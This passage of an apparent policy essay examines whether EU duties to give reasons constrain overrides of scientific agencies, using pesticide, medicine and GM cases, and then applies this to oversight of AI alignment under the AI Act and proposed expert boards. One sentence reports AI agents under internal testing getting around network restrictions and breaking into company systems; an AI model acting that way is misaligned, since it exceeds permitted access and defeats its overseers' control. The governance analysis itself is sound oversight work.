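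If the Commission wrongly permits a pesticide, the harm may be just as large but spread across thousands of people, each with too little at stake to pay for a lawsuit. Until recently, the courts were also unlikely to hear their cases. Approving a pesticide does not change a neighbour's legal rights, and the third route does not help the neighbour because farmers cannot spray the pesticide until a national authority has authorised a product.

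The Brussels regional government, which had banned glyphosate on its territory, challenged the EU's 2017 renewal of the weedkiller's approval. In December 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed that the region could not sue because the renewal did not concern it directly.

People in this position can sometimes go through the national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid. The 2019 *Blaise* case on pesticide safety began when French activists were tried for damaging containers of weedkiller. They argued that the EU's rules on pesticides were too weak, and the criminal court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the rules but interpreted them strictly. But breaking the law is a risky way to get a question before a judge, and a national court may decline to refer it.

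Because of this imbalance, the Commission has more reason to fear a lawsuit for being more cautious than its experts than for being less cautious. A member state or the Parliament can sue over a permit, but may not want to. The governments most opposed to a pesticide may have been outvoted, and others may have farmers who use it.

### Internal review after 2021

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that the EU has joined, requires its parties to give the public access to justice in environmental matters. In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained to the convention's compliance committee that EU rules on standing breached this requirement, and the committee agreed. The EU's existing Aarhus Regulation let environmental organisations ask an institution to review only acts addressed to particular persons, such as the authorisation of a company's GM crop, so it did not cover pesticide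 approvals, which are general rules.

The EU amended the regulation in October 2021 to bring its law into line with the convention (Council of the European Union, 2021, preamble). An environmental organisation can now request an internal review of any non-legislative act that has legal and external effects and may break environmental law. According to IEU Monitoring, the act no longer has to pursue an environmental aim.

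The organisation must send its request within eight weeks of the act's publication, and the institution then has up to 22 weeks to reply. If the institution refuses, it addresses the refusal to the organisation, which can therefore challenge that refusal in the General Court without passing the *Plaumann* test for standing, which the procedure leaves unchanged.

Since April 2023 other members of the public can also request a review. They must either show that the act impairs their rights and affects them more directly than the public at large, or collect at least 4,000 signatures from five or more member states, with at least 250 from each. The beekeeper might qualify the first way. If she went to court and lost, the institution could claim back only reasonable costs, a limit the legislators hoped would make such cases more affordable.

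PAN Europe used the new right almost immediately. It calls its action over cypermethrin the first challenge by a civil society organisation to a pesticide approval at this level. Funding remains a difficulty because PAN Europe, which acknowledges financial support from the EU's LIFE programme, depends partly on money managed by the Commission it sues.

The reform covers only environmental law, so a patient group that thought the Commission had approved a dangerous medicine could not use it. Such a group also cannot easily sue directly. Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients' association* describes a case in which patients wanted a medicine that the Commission had refused to authorise. The General Court held that the refusal concerned only the manufacturer's right to sell the medicine and was not a regulatory act. According to ALTIUS's *EU General Court bars patient association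 from challenging medicine authorisation refusal*, such associations can still intervene in support of somebody else's case, but that does not help them if the manufacturer decides not to sue.

Internal review also leaves the institution to judge its own act. De Lucia, in *New Aarhus Regulation and the Defensive Behaviour of the European Legislator*, credits the reform with letting more applicants request a review of more kinds of acts, but not with making the procedure fair. The deadline is also harsh. An organisation has eight weeks to find the flaws in a decision that the Commission may have prepared for years, and it cannot later raise in court an objection that it left out of its request.

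The most serious gap is that the act stays in force even if the organisation wins, because the organisation is challenging the refusal to review the act rather than the act itself. The institution must then answer the request again, and may find new reasons to keep the act. In its May 2026 letter, PAN Europe reminded the Commission that Article 266 of the Treaty obliged it to give full effect to the cypermethrin judgment. But the judges had annulled only the refusal, so the Commission could argue that it only had to give a new answer.

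### Whether an overridden agency could sue

EU law almost certainly does not let an agency sue when an institution overrides its opinion, even though the agency knows the science best and would not need to hire experts to find the decision's weak points. Article 263 does not list agencies among the bodies with an automatic right to sue. EFSA has legal personality, so it could try to sue as a company would. But approving a pesticide against EFSA's advice does not change its legal position, because its duty was to give an opinion and it had already done so.

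The closest precedent involves the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that checks how EU bodies handle personal data. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data it had kept too long. The Parliament and Council then amended Europol's rules. The supervisor sued both institutions, arguing that the amendments retroactively legalised the storage and in effect cancelled its decision.

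On 6 September 2023 the General Court dismissed the European Data Protection Supervisor's case against the Europol Regulation amendments as inadmissible, because the new provisions did not directly affect the supervisor's legal situation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Order of the General Court in Case T-578/22*, 2023). The supervisor appealed, relying on a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice let the Parliament sue to protect its powers before the Treaty gave it that right. Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona sided with the supervisor in May 2025, as Riehle reports in *AG: EDPS Has Right to Act against Europol Regulation Amendments*.

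His view would be hard to extend to EFSA. The supervisor had taken a binding decision, which the legislators arguably undid. EFSA's opinions are not binding, so an institution that rejects one takes no power away from EFSA. EFSA would have a better argument if the Commission skipped a legally required consultation, because that would deprive EFSA of its role.

There is also a good reason not to let agencies sue. EFSA's opinions carry weight partly because it has no stake in what politicians do with them. If it could sue whenever politicians disagreed with it, its scientists would become a party to the political dispute. EFSA can still help a challenger considerably by publishing an opinion that others can use, as ECHA's committee did for the Parliament over chromium trioxide.

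### How long a case takes

The Council adopted the virginiamycin ban on 17 December 1998, and Pfizer sued on 18 January 1999. In July it asked for priority treatment. The Court of First Instance said it took this request into account as far as the volume of written argument allowed, but the written stage lasted until October 2000. The court heard the case in July 2001 and gave judgment on 11 September 2002, nearly three years and nine months after the ban. The cypermethrin case took longer, from the renewal in November 2021 to the judgment in December 2025.

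Suing does not suspend an EU act, so in both cases the side that the institution's decision favoured kept its advantage until the case ended. Pfizer lost its European market while it waited for a judgment, and farmers sprayed cypermethrin while PAN Europe waited for one.

### Suspending a decision while the case is pending

A court can suspend an act if the applicant has an arguable case, shows that it will suffer serious and irreparable damage without a suspension (urgency), and has interests that outweigh those on the other side. The president of the court normally decides, on limited evidence and without settling who is right.

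Pfizer applied on 15 February 1999, and Alpharma, the maker of bacitracin zinc, made a similar application. The president refused both on 30 June, the last day the two antibiotics could be legal anywhere in the EU. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999), he considered the dispute about the precautionary principle too complex to resolve at that stage, so he concentrated on urgency and the balance of interests.

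To show urgency, the companies had to prove that the ban could threaten their existence or do lasting damage to their market shares. They could still sell outside the EU, and neither had shown that its factory would close. The president also compared their sales of the antibiotics with their total turnover, which makes a suspension harder to get for a large company with many products than for a small one with one. The ban was also not final, because the Commission had to re-examine it.

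On the balance of interests, he wrote that protecting public health "must take precedence over economic considerations". He could not rule out that resistance would spread to people, and he gave that possibility more weight than Pfizer's lost sales, without finding that virginiamycin was dangerous. The President of the Court of Justice dismissed Pfizer's appeal on 18 November 1999.

This ranking makes it very difficult to suspend an override that is more cautious than the agency's opinion. It could help a government that sued directly over a pesticide approval to get the approval suspended. It does little for an environmental organisation, because suspending the Commission's refusal to review an approval would leave the approval in force.

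Institutions, too, must show urgency when they ask for a judgment to be suspended. After losing *Artegodan*, the Commission asked the President of the Court of Justice to suspend the judgment during its appeal, which would have kept the appetite suppressants off the market. He refused on 8 May 2003 because the matter was not urgent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003).

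### Proving an error without winning

Even a challenger who proves a manifest error may lose. In December 2020 the Commission followed EFSA and banned mancozeb, a fungicide for potatoes, vines and other crops. EFSA had identified six critical areas of concern, and the Commission cited three of them in the recitals: mancozeb was toxic for reproduction, it disrupted hormones, and workers in treated fields and people nearby would be exposed to too much of it.

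Two manufacturers challenged the mancozeb ban in *UPL Europe and Indofil Industries (Netherlands) v Commission* (2025). The EU General Court found that the Commission had made a manifest error by describing mancozeb as "classified" in the stricter of two categories for reproductive toxicity. ECHA's committee had only proposed that classification, and mancozeb was still formally in the milder category. The Commission adopted the stricter classification less than three months after the ban, but the judges assessed the ban under the law in force on the day it was adopted.

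The ban survived because the other two reasons were enough to support it. The manufacturers challenged those too, but the judges found that the arguments were raised too late and would have failed anyway. The litigation took almost five years and three judgments. The companies showed that the Commission was wrong on one point, but they had to pay all the costs of the final round.

An institution can therefore protect a ban, but not a permit, by giving several independent reasons for it. A pesticide has to meet every approval criterion, so one unproven criterion can defeat an approval, as happened with cypermethrin, where evidence on spray drift was missing. Opponents of a permit have more trouble getting into court than a manufacturer does, but they may have less to prove once they are there.

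### What annulment does

When a court annuls an act, it treats the act as if it had never existed. If Pfizer had won, virginiamycin would have returned to the list of authorised additives. The court can keep an annulled act in force for a time if removing it suddenly would cause harm. The institution that adopted the act must comply with the judgment, but the court does not write the new decision for it.

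What the institution can do next depends on why it lost. If its reasons were inadequate, it may adopt the same decision again with better ones. If it failed to consult a committee, it can hold the consultation and start again, as the Commission could have done for the Amflora potato if BASF had still wanted to sell it. A manifest error is harder to repair because the institution usually needs new evidence or a different line of argument. Better reasons will not help if the institution had no power to act, as the Court of Justice found in *Artegodan*.

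The best-known example of re-adoption is a sanctions case unrelated to science. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the measure as far as it concerned him, mainly because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct these failings.

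The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, received his comments and put him back on the list on 28 November 2008, within the three months. He sued again, and the General Court annulled the new listing in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in July 2013 because the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations. Stating reasons had been enough to restore the freeze but not to defend it in court. The UN had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012. By then the EU had frozen his assets for eleven years, more than four of them after his first victory.

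## Whether having to explain an override makes it politically costly

The Commission lost the cypermethrin case, accepted that its critics had been right on four points and kept the insecticide on the market. A legal defeat does not necessarily hurt the people who made the decision. A duty to give reasons will deter them only if an override has a political cost, meaning that they lose something they care about, such as votes, reputation, allies, time or the decision itself.

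### Who bears the costs

Suppose a health commissioner wants to renew the approval of a pesticide for which EFSA has found no safe use. Her officials have to gather evidence, draft the recitals and defend them before the national representatives. They do most of this work, but she also loses whatever else they could have done in that time.

If a court annuls the renewal, the Commission pays legal costs and has to start again. The commissioner responsible may have left by then. When the Court of Justice ruled on cypermethrin in December 2025, a new Commission had been in office for a year, although under the same president. Annulment can even suit a politician. A minister who bans a safe product to please voters gets credit for the ban. If judges overturn it, she can blame them for the product's return, and she avoids the shortages the ban would have caused.

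An override can bring the commissioner bad publicity within days if journalists notice it and their readers care. Damage to reputation lasts longer but mainly affects the Commission, whose next proposal may meet more suspicion from Parliament and national governments.

Blame for actual harm could do the most political damage. If a commissioner approves a pesticide against EFSA's advice and it poisons a river, her opponents can quote the agency's warning. But if it slowly reduces the number of wild bees, nobody may be able to connect the loss to her decision. Banning a pesticide that EFSA considers safe has more obvious victims, because farmers know at once that they have lost it and who is responsible, while nobody can identify the people whom the ban saved from illness.

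Much of the political damage from an override would occur without any duty to give reasons, because EFSA publishes its opinions and anyone can compare them with the decision. The duty adds effort and legal risk. It also makes it harder for the commissioner to deny later that she knew about the danger, unless the recitals are as uninformative as those on cypermethrin.

### How the cost of explaining can screen decisions

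In the United States, judges check whether a federal agency has examined the relevant data and explained its decision satisfactorily, a practice called hard look review. Critics say that judges cannot follow the science, that agency lawyers can write a plausible justification for almost anything, and that writing one takes a great deal of staff time. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, accepts these criticisms for the sake of argument and concludes that the explanation is useful because it takes so much effort. An agency will make that effort only if it values the policy highly. If the judges broadly share the agency's aims, they can treat the effort as evidence that the policy is good, even if they understand none of the science.

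In his example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposes a limit on a workplace pollutant. The limit could save anywhere from 0 to 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. Only OSHA knows the true figure. Given what the limit would cost the economy, OSHA considers it worthwhile above 12 lives, while the judges would want at least 18. If OSHA adopts the limit with hardly any explanation, the judges can infer only that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, so they strike it down.

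Now suppose that OSHA also prepares a detailed record, and that the work is as much of a burden to it as saving four lives is a benefit. It would do this work only if the limit saved at least 16 lives. The judges can now infer that the limit saves between 16 and 20 lives, or 18 on average, and they uphold it.

The effort of compiling the record also stops weaker proposals. If the limit would save 14 lives, OSHA would want it, but not enough to compile the record, so it would drop the idea and no court would review it. Stephenson points out that judges can become more hostile to regulation without striking down more rules, because agencies anticipate their reaction. For the same reason, the number of overrides that EU courts annul is a poor measure of how many the duty to give reasons has prevented.

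The mechanism works less well if the agency has political motives. In another version of the example, OSHA values both the lives saved, from 0 to 20, and a political benefit worth the equivalent of 0 to 20 more. It will act if the total exceeds 10. The judges consider the political benefit irrelevant and want at least 15 lives saved. Stephenson calculates that a record costing the equivalent of 10 lives would persuade them. If the two benefits are independent of each other, the correct figure is 15, because middling totals are then more likely than extreme ones. If OSHA produces such a record, the judges know that the total is at least 25. But a limit that saves 5 lives and brings a political benefit worth 20 reaches that total, just as one that saves 20 lives and brings a benefit worth 5 does. A government that wants something badly enough can therefore produce the explanation and go ahead.

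The work of explaining can also stop policies regardless of their merit. In 1992 a US federal appeals court struck down OSHA's exposure limits for 428 air contaminants because the agency had not adequately explained the risk from each one. The judges acknowledged that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse every substance in detail. A government that overrides its experts on a single prominent product does not face that shortage of resources.

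Stephenson concedes that judges and officials do not describe hard look review in his terms, though he thinks they may act on the intuition without stating it. A bigger problem is that his reasoning may not apply to EU overrides. In his model, the agency that writes the explanation is the expert, so its enthusiasm is evidence about the facts. When the Commission overrides EFSA, the experts have already disagreed with it, so a 300-page justification may show only how much the Commission wants the override. Judges who apply *Pfizer* are supposed to examine the scientific quality of the reasons, which a long justification does not guarantee.

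The duty to explain probably does most to prevent overrides that nobody wants very much. A commissioner who mildly dislikes a food colouring will not assign a team of toxicologists to spend a year justifying a ban. The same year of work is a minor burden when farmers are blockading motorways over a pesticide.

### Reasons that others can use later

Paskalev says that once an authority has published its reasons, others can hold it to them, as with the regulator that subsidised strawberries for the sake of public health. But he adds that published reasons limit an authority only if it would suffer for going back on them. It might lose credibility, a supervising body might censure it, its directors might lose their jobs or bonuses, or a court might reverse its decision. He thinks this constraint works particularly well in the EU because the institutions constantly need each other's cooperation.

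Paskalev's own example, the Amflora potato, only partly supports his claim. According to him, EFSA badly damaged its credibility when it changed its reasoning about the potato's antibiotic-resistance gene, but the Commission authorised the crop anyway.

The political cost also depends on the kind of reason an authority gives. Paskalev imagines an Italian politician who wants to restrict pasta imports. If he says that pasta is an expression of Italian culture, nobody can prove him wrong. If he produces figures showing that Italian pasta-making is about to disappear, his opponents can check them, even if his real aim is to protect a few companies. The Commission made a checkable claim of this kind when it said that EFSA had confirmed which impurity in cypermethrin mattered, and the judges found no document to support it. Vaguer reasons are therefore safer for officials, unless a court treats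 vagueness as a breach in itself.

### How often the Commission departs from its agencies

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the Commission departs from the opinions of EFSA, the EMA and ECHA. Counting would be difficult because the Commission can say it has accepted an agency's concern and resolved it with a condition. The available evidence varies greatly by field.

The Commission had not overridden a scientific agency opinion on a GM crop when *Commission’s GM Review and Reform Proposal* appeared in 2015, leaving aside crops on which it never decided. The article suggests this might be normal, because politicians have little left to manage if experts call a product safe, and hardly any sensible politician would authorise a product that experts call unsafe.

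Politicians have nevertheless authorised pesticides in that situation. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 12/2013/MDC* examined the approval of ten substances on which EFSA had expressed reservations. The manufacturers of some had to supply further data after approval, and in two of the ten cases those data led the Commission to tighten the conditions or propose doing so. It limited how much haloxyfop-P farmers could apply, and how often, to protect groundwater. It also proposed to restrict malathion to greenhouses because the new data did not show that the risk to birds was acceptable.

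In a later inquiry, the European Ombudsman's staff inspected the files on five more substances that the Commission had approved. For each, EFSA had either identified a critical area of concern or found no safe use. According to the Ombudsman's 2020 *Decision in joint cases 1570/2018/JF-JN and 1973/2018/JF-JN*, the Commission's reports did not clearly explain why it had approved the substances despite EFSA's conclusions. According to the Ombudsman's preliminary findings, the Commission had not asked EFSA to clarify its conclusions on three of them: flazasulfuron, isofetamid and epoxiconazole.

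The Commission replied that it and the national governments had agreed that EFSA's concerns did not apply to every use, and that national authorities could examine the rest. EFSA partly supported this, saying that some uses it had been unable to call safe might be safe with restrictions the manufacturers had not proposed. The Ombudsman answered that EFSA, not the Commission, should have assessed those uses. The Commission also admitted that two of its reports were hard for non-experts to understand.

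The inquiry looked at these files because of EFSA's concerns, so they cannot show how common such approvals are. PAN Europe (2020) cites Commission figures that put the share of approval decisions requesting further data from the manufacturer at between 37% and 60%. That share does not measure how often EFSA was overridden, since the Commission can ask for confirmation on a point that did not worry EFSA much.

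The Commission has also departed from advice on medicines and chemicals. Pink Sheet's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug* reports that it refused to approve a French company's medicine for a rare disease, although both the EMA's committee and the national representatives had supported approval. It also permitted uses of chromium trioxide after ECHA's committee had found serious shortcomings in the data.

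EU institutions have departed from expert advice since *Pfizer*, contrary to Paskalev's general claim in 2012 that the burden of justification was so heavy that they "effectively never did it again". His own paper describes *Gowan*, in which the Commission restricted a fungicide in 2006, as such a departure. The pesticide approvals are further counterexamples.

A narrower version of his claim is easier to defend, which is that *Pfizer* may have changed how institutions describe their overrides more than how often they make them. In *Pfizer* the Council openly recorded its disagreement with SCAN. The Commission has since tended to say that it is managing a risk that EFSA found, or that EFSA's concern covers only some uses. *Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance* cites research by Szajkowska that fits this reading. She found that economic concerns and consumer preferences can make EU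 food standards looser or stricter than the science alone would suggest, and that scientific language often obscures the role of these socio-economic assumptions. A count of overrides based on official reasons would miss many of these decisions.

### Deterrence, agreement and cover

Even where overrides are rare, the duty to give reasons may not be the cause. The Commission may want to refuse to authorise a soybean but follow EFSA because it fears having to meet the *Pfizer* test. It may also agree with EFSA, or find it convenient to let EFSA take the blame.

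The best evidence of deterrence is the Commission's long delay over maize 1507, which is hard to explain if the Commission agreed with EFSA about the crop. It may have avoided writing a refusal because it feared the courts, but a refusal would also have angered the governments and companies that supported the maize.

On most GM imports, agreement and convenience explain the record at least as well. A minister who follows expert advice can tell critics of the result that she had no choice, and can blame the experts if it goes wrong. She loses both excuses if she overrides the advice. MacAulay, Fafard and colleagues (2023), in *Just following the science*, studied this habit in governments' responses to COVID-19. They call it an abdication of the cabinet's responsibility for its own decisions, and warn that senior officials may take the public blame and lose their credibility.

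Paskalev suspects that *Pfizer* made the habit worse. He says the EU set up more expert agencies after the judgment, which left the Commission with even less evidence of its own to cite. The timing only partly supports him, since EFSA predates the judgment. But he is right about the incentive. If following experts is legally safe and disagreeing with them takes a year of work, a cautious official will follow them even when she has good reason not to. A duty to give reasons can therefore deter sensible overrides as well as reckless ones.

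### Whether voters punish an override

A politician loses votes over an override only if voters notice it, trust the experts more than the politician, and care enough to change their vote. Experiments on expert advice cast some doubt on the last two conditions.

In May 2020, researchers surveyed 1,131 adults in Lombardy, the Italian region that COVID-19 first hit hardest. Mike Farjam reports that people supported restrictions more when scientists alone recommended them than when politicians appeared alongside the scientists. This suggests that scientists have some authority that politicians lack, and that a politician who contradicts them might lose public support.

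*Trusting Covid-19 Recommendations* suggests the opposite. Its participants were more likely to disagree with advice to avoid social gatherings if they read that it came from experts. The reaction was weaker for advice that was easier to follow, such as taking exercise. If experts ask people to give up something they value, a politician who overrides the experts may gain votes.

Party loyalty can also affect how people judge a scientific finding. In an American experiment, 5,566 people read the Environmental Protection Agency's defence of spraying citrus crops with antibiotics. The agency had defended the practice in much the same way under Presidents Trump and Biden, so the researchers could vary the administration without changing the scientific arguments. When people read about the administration they opposed, their support for the spraying fell by 26%, they trusted the agency's evaluation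 less, and they gave 15% more to a group campaigning against the practice. Their overall willingness to pay for citrus products did not change. When a government overrides such an agency, its supporters may therefore be sceptical of the agency, while its opponents may already be hostile to the government.

None of these experiments measured what happens to a politician who has overruled a scientific agency, and surveys might exaggerate the penalty. PoliSciData's *Survey vs Field* summarises a meta-analysis of how voters react to corruption. In survey experiments, information about corruption cut a politician's support by about 32 percentage points, but in field experiments, which test such information in real elections, the effect was close to zero. A survey respondent can reject a corrupt candidate without giving anything up, whereas a real voter may have to abandon a party she likes. If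 voters hardly punish corruption, they are unlikely to punish a commissioner over a disputed estimate of spray drift.

European commissioners do not stand for election. Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, and only with a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, which is far too drastic a response to a decision on one pesticide. National ministers face voters, but they do not sign most of these decisions.

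### An American override that failed

An American dispute over emergency contraception shows what happens when an override is highly visible. In December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was about to let girls and women of any age buy the pill Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Sebelius argued that the manufacturer's studies did not cover the youngest girls who can become pregnant, at around 11. The head of the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, said publicly that she agreed with her scientists that the pill was safe. Girls under 17 still needed a prescription.

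In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (April 2013), federal judge Edward Korman called the secretary's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions on this type of pill within 30 days. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA removed the age limit for Plan B One-Step.

The override ultimately failed, and the judge criticized it severely. Sebelius's written reasons had given him specific claims to test against what the FDA knew. Yet she stayed in office until 2014, and President Obama, who had publicly supported her decision, won re-election in November 2012, while the restriction was still in force. If the override was meant to avoid a row about teenage sex before the election, it had succeeded before the judge ruled.

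The case was also easier for a court than most European cases are. The FDA had already found the pill safe and was ready to approve it, so the judge could order the approval, which an EU court normally cannot do.

### Juncker's complaint about blame

National governments can vote against a GM crop without explaining themselves and leave the Commission to authorise it. According to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), when Jean-Claude Juncker set out his priorities as Commission President in 2014, he said it was not right that the Commission was "legally forced to authorise" such products when a clear majority of governments opposed them. He wanted the majority view of elected governments to count for at least as much as scientific advice. In September 2016 he made the same complaint about the weedkiller glyphosate, saying it was "not democracy" that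 the Commission had to decide when governments could not agree whether to ban it.

Juncker was right that governments used the Commission as a shield. But the Commission was free to refuse, so saying it was "legally forced" was also a way to shift blame to the rules and EFSA.

In February 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee's procedure. The committee would count only votes for and against, so abstentions would no longer make a majority harder to reach. It would publish how each government had voted. After a deadlock, the Commission could call a further meeting at ministerial level and could ask the Council for a non-binding opinion. Meanwhile, as Greens/EFA's *GM maize for cultivation* (2017) complained, the Commission kept sending governments new GM drafts under the rules Juncker had called undemocratic.

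The change to abstentions would not have prevented every deadlock. Six governments abstained in the March 2017 vote on MON 810 maize, and the committee would have deadlocked even if they had not been counted. The 14 opponents would have made up 64% of the states that took a side, above the required 55%, but they would have represented only about 56% of those states' population, short of the required 65%.

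Publishing the votes might have mattered more, because a minister who told voters at home that she opposed a crop could no longer quietly abstain in Brussels. Some evidence suggests that governments vote with their home audience in mind. CAP Reform compares their positions on maize 1507 in February 2014 with their votes in January 2017, after they had gained the right to ban the crop at home. Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania had switched from opposing to supporting it, and three other opponents now abstained, although EFSA's basic conclusion had not changed. Voting in favour was presumably less risky politically for those ministers once it no longer meant GM maize in their own fields. However, Sweden moved the other way, and by the appeal committee's vote in March the number of opponents had risen from 13 to 16.

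Even if votes had been published, governments would not have had to explain them, so a minister could have voted against EFSA's conclusion without addressing any of its findings. The proposal also needed the agreement of the Council, where the same governments would have had to approve making their own votes public. The Council had not agreed by the time the Commission withdrew the proposal.

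## Whether such a duty could protect a negative verdict on AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is watching. Suppose a group of states asked an international body of experts to test the most powerful systems, and the body concluded that one was not safely aligned. Under a treaty modelled on EU law, the states could still let the developer release the system or train a larger version with more computing power. But they would have to publish their reasons, and a court could annul the decision if those reasons did not answer the experts' findings.

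Such a treaty would protect the verdict only if six premises held:

1. The states cannot let the system go ahead without a formal act.
2. Reasons good enough to answer the experts are hard to produce.
3. The states can publish those reasons despite commercial and military secrets.
4. Somebody has both the right and a motive to sue.
5. A court with authority over the states rules before any harm occurs.
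6. Losing in court hurts the people who took the decision.

No such body exists yet. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). The US government opposes international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a Canadian proposal for a Technology Stability Board. The closest equivalent already in force is a procedure in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

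### Expert alerts under the EU AI Act

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

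Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes to it.

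The panel needs a majority of its members, 31 of the current 60, to issue an alert, and it must give reasons. But Article 90, which *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* reproduces, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert, and no provision requires it to give reasons.

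The same regulation does require the AI Office to give reasons for smaller refusals. The Office must do so if it turns down the panel's request to obtain documents from a developer, or a national authority's request for the panel's help, but not if it decides to do nothing about a warning of systemic risk.

Closing an alert is arguably a decision, in which case the general duty to give reasons applies anyway. But the closure changes nobody's legal position, and the panel would have even more trouble suing than EFSA because it is only an advisory body.

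The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, prohibit systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and simplify paperwork for smaller companies. In November, the scientific panel's tasks still included alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

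The panel does not seem to have issued an alert so far. Neither the report on the November meeting nor the Commission's page on the panel mentions one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. However, the Commission appointed the panel only two months before that year ended. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

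This silence is not conclusive, because an alert might never become public. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal business secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", but the regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the panel can influence the AI Office informally. But if the AI Office ignored an alert, the experts could not make it explain why.

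### Two proposals for stronger bodies

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government runs a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. She proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the power to forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a new one internally. At several checkpoints, beginning before training, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

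The President could halt training at once, but the board would have the final say on resuming it. Politicians would keep the strategic decisions, such as whether to negotiate with a rival country after a pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for choosing the board's members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but need not accept them. This requirement is quite close to a duty to give reasons, and she considers it too weak for AGI.

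In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) initially ask only for publication, which is much more modest. An AI developer, for example, would keep a record of its important decisions and name the people who can stop a dangerous system. The next step would include an independent body of five to seven people, which would collect this kind of information from developers, investors and governments. It would publish a reasoned judgment on whether each response was adequate, but would not test models and could not stop anything. One precedent they give is Lagrådet, a Swedish council of senior judges that gives a public opinion on whether a bill is legally sound. The government can go ahead regardless of the opinion, but everyone can see that it has done so.

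Their second step would also put a supervisor inside each company, with a contractual power to stop certain actions. Anyone who overrode the supervisor would have to publish their name and their reason, and the supervisor would have to record its own decisions not to act. They leave licences and sanctions to legislators, and concede that a contract will not restrain a company that wants to escape it.

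A duty to give reasons falls between these designs. Politicians could overrule the experts, as they can overrule Lagrådet but could not overrule the AGI board. But a court could strike down their decision if they gave poor reasons for it, a risk the Swedish government does not face when it overrules Lagrådet.

### Whether going ahead requires a formal act

Developers generally do not need a government's permission to train a model. If an international body published a negative verdict on an AI system tomorrow, a government that wanted the system could let it go ahead by doing nothing, and there would be no decision to explain or annul. Europe's deadlocks over GM crops show how readily governments avoid making a decision. But a GM crop stays off the market until the Commission authorises it, whereas an AI system would go ahead by default.

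The treaty could solve this by banning certain steps until the states permit them, but it would have to list the right steps. A ban on release alone would come too late, because AI agents can cause harm while a company is still training and testing them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

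The AI Act also leaves some models uncovered before release. Its text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Checkpoints like those in the AGI proposal would cover more, because they begin before training and apply to internal use.

Software also changes more easily than a pesticide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluation should cover only the version that the evaluators tested. This is scientifically sound, but a developer could slightly alter a rejected model and present it as a new, unevaluated one. To prevent this, the treaty would have to ban every new version until the body had cleared it.

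### How much the default rule decides

Even if the treaty requires a vote, the result may depend mostly on what happens when neither side wins. Suppose that after a negative verdict, 20 states vote on whether a system may go ahead. Nine vote to proceed, eight to stop it, and three abstain. Neither side has the 11 votes needed for a majority of the 20 states, or the 14 needed for two-thirds.

| Default rule | Votes needed to change the result | 9 to proceed, 8 to stop | 8 to proceed, 9 to stop |
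|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 11 to stop | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Stop | 11 to proceed | Stops | Stops |
| Stop unless a two-thirds majority gives reasons | 14 to proceed, with published reasons | Stops | Stops |

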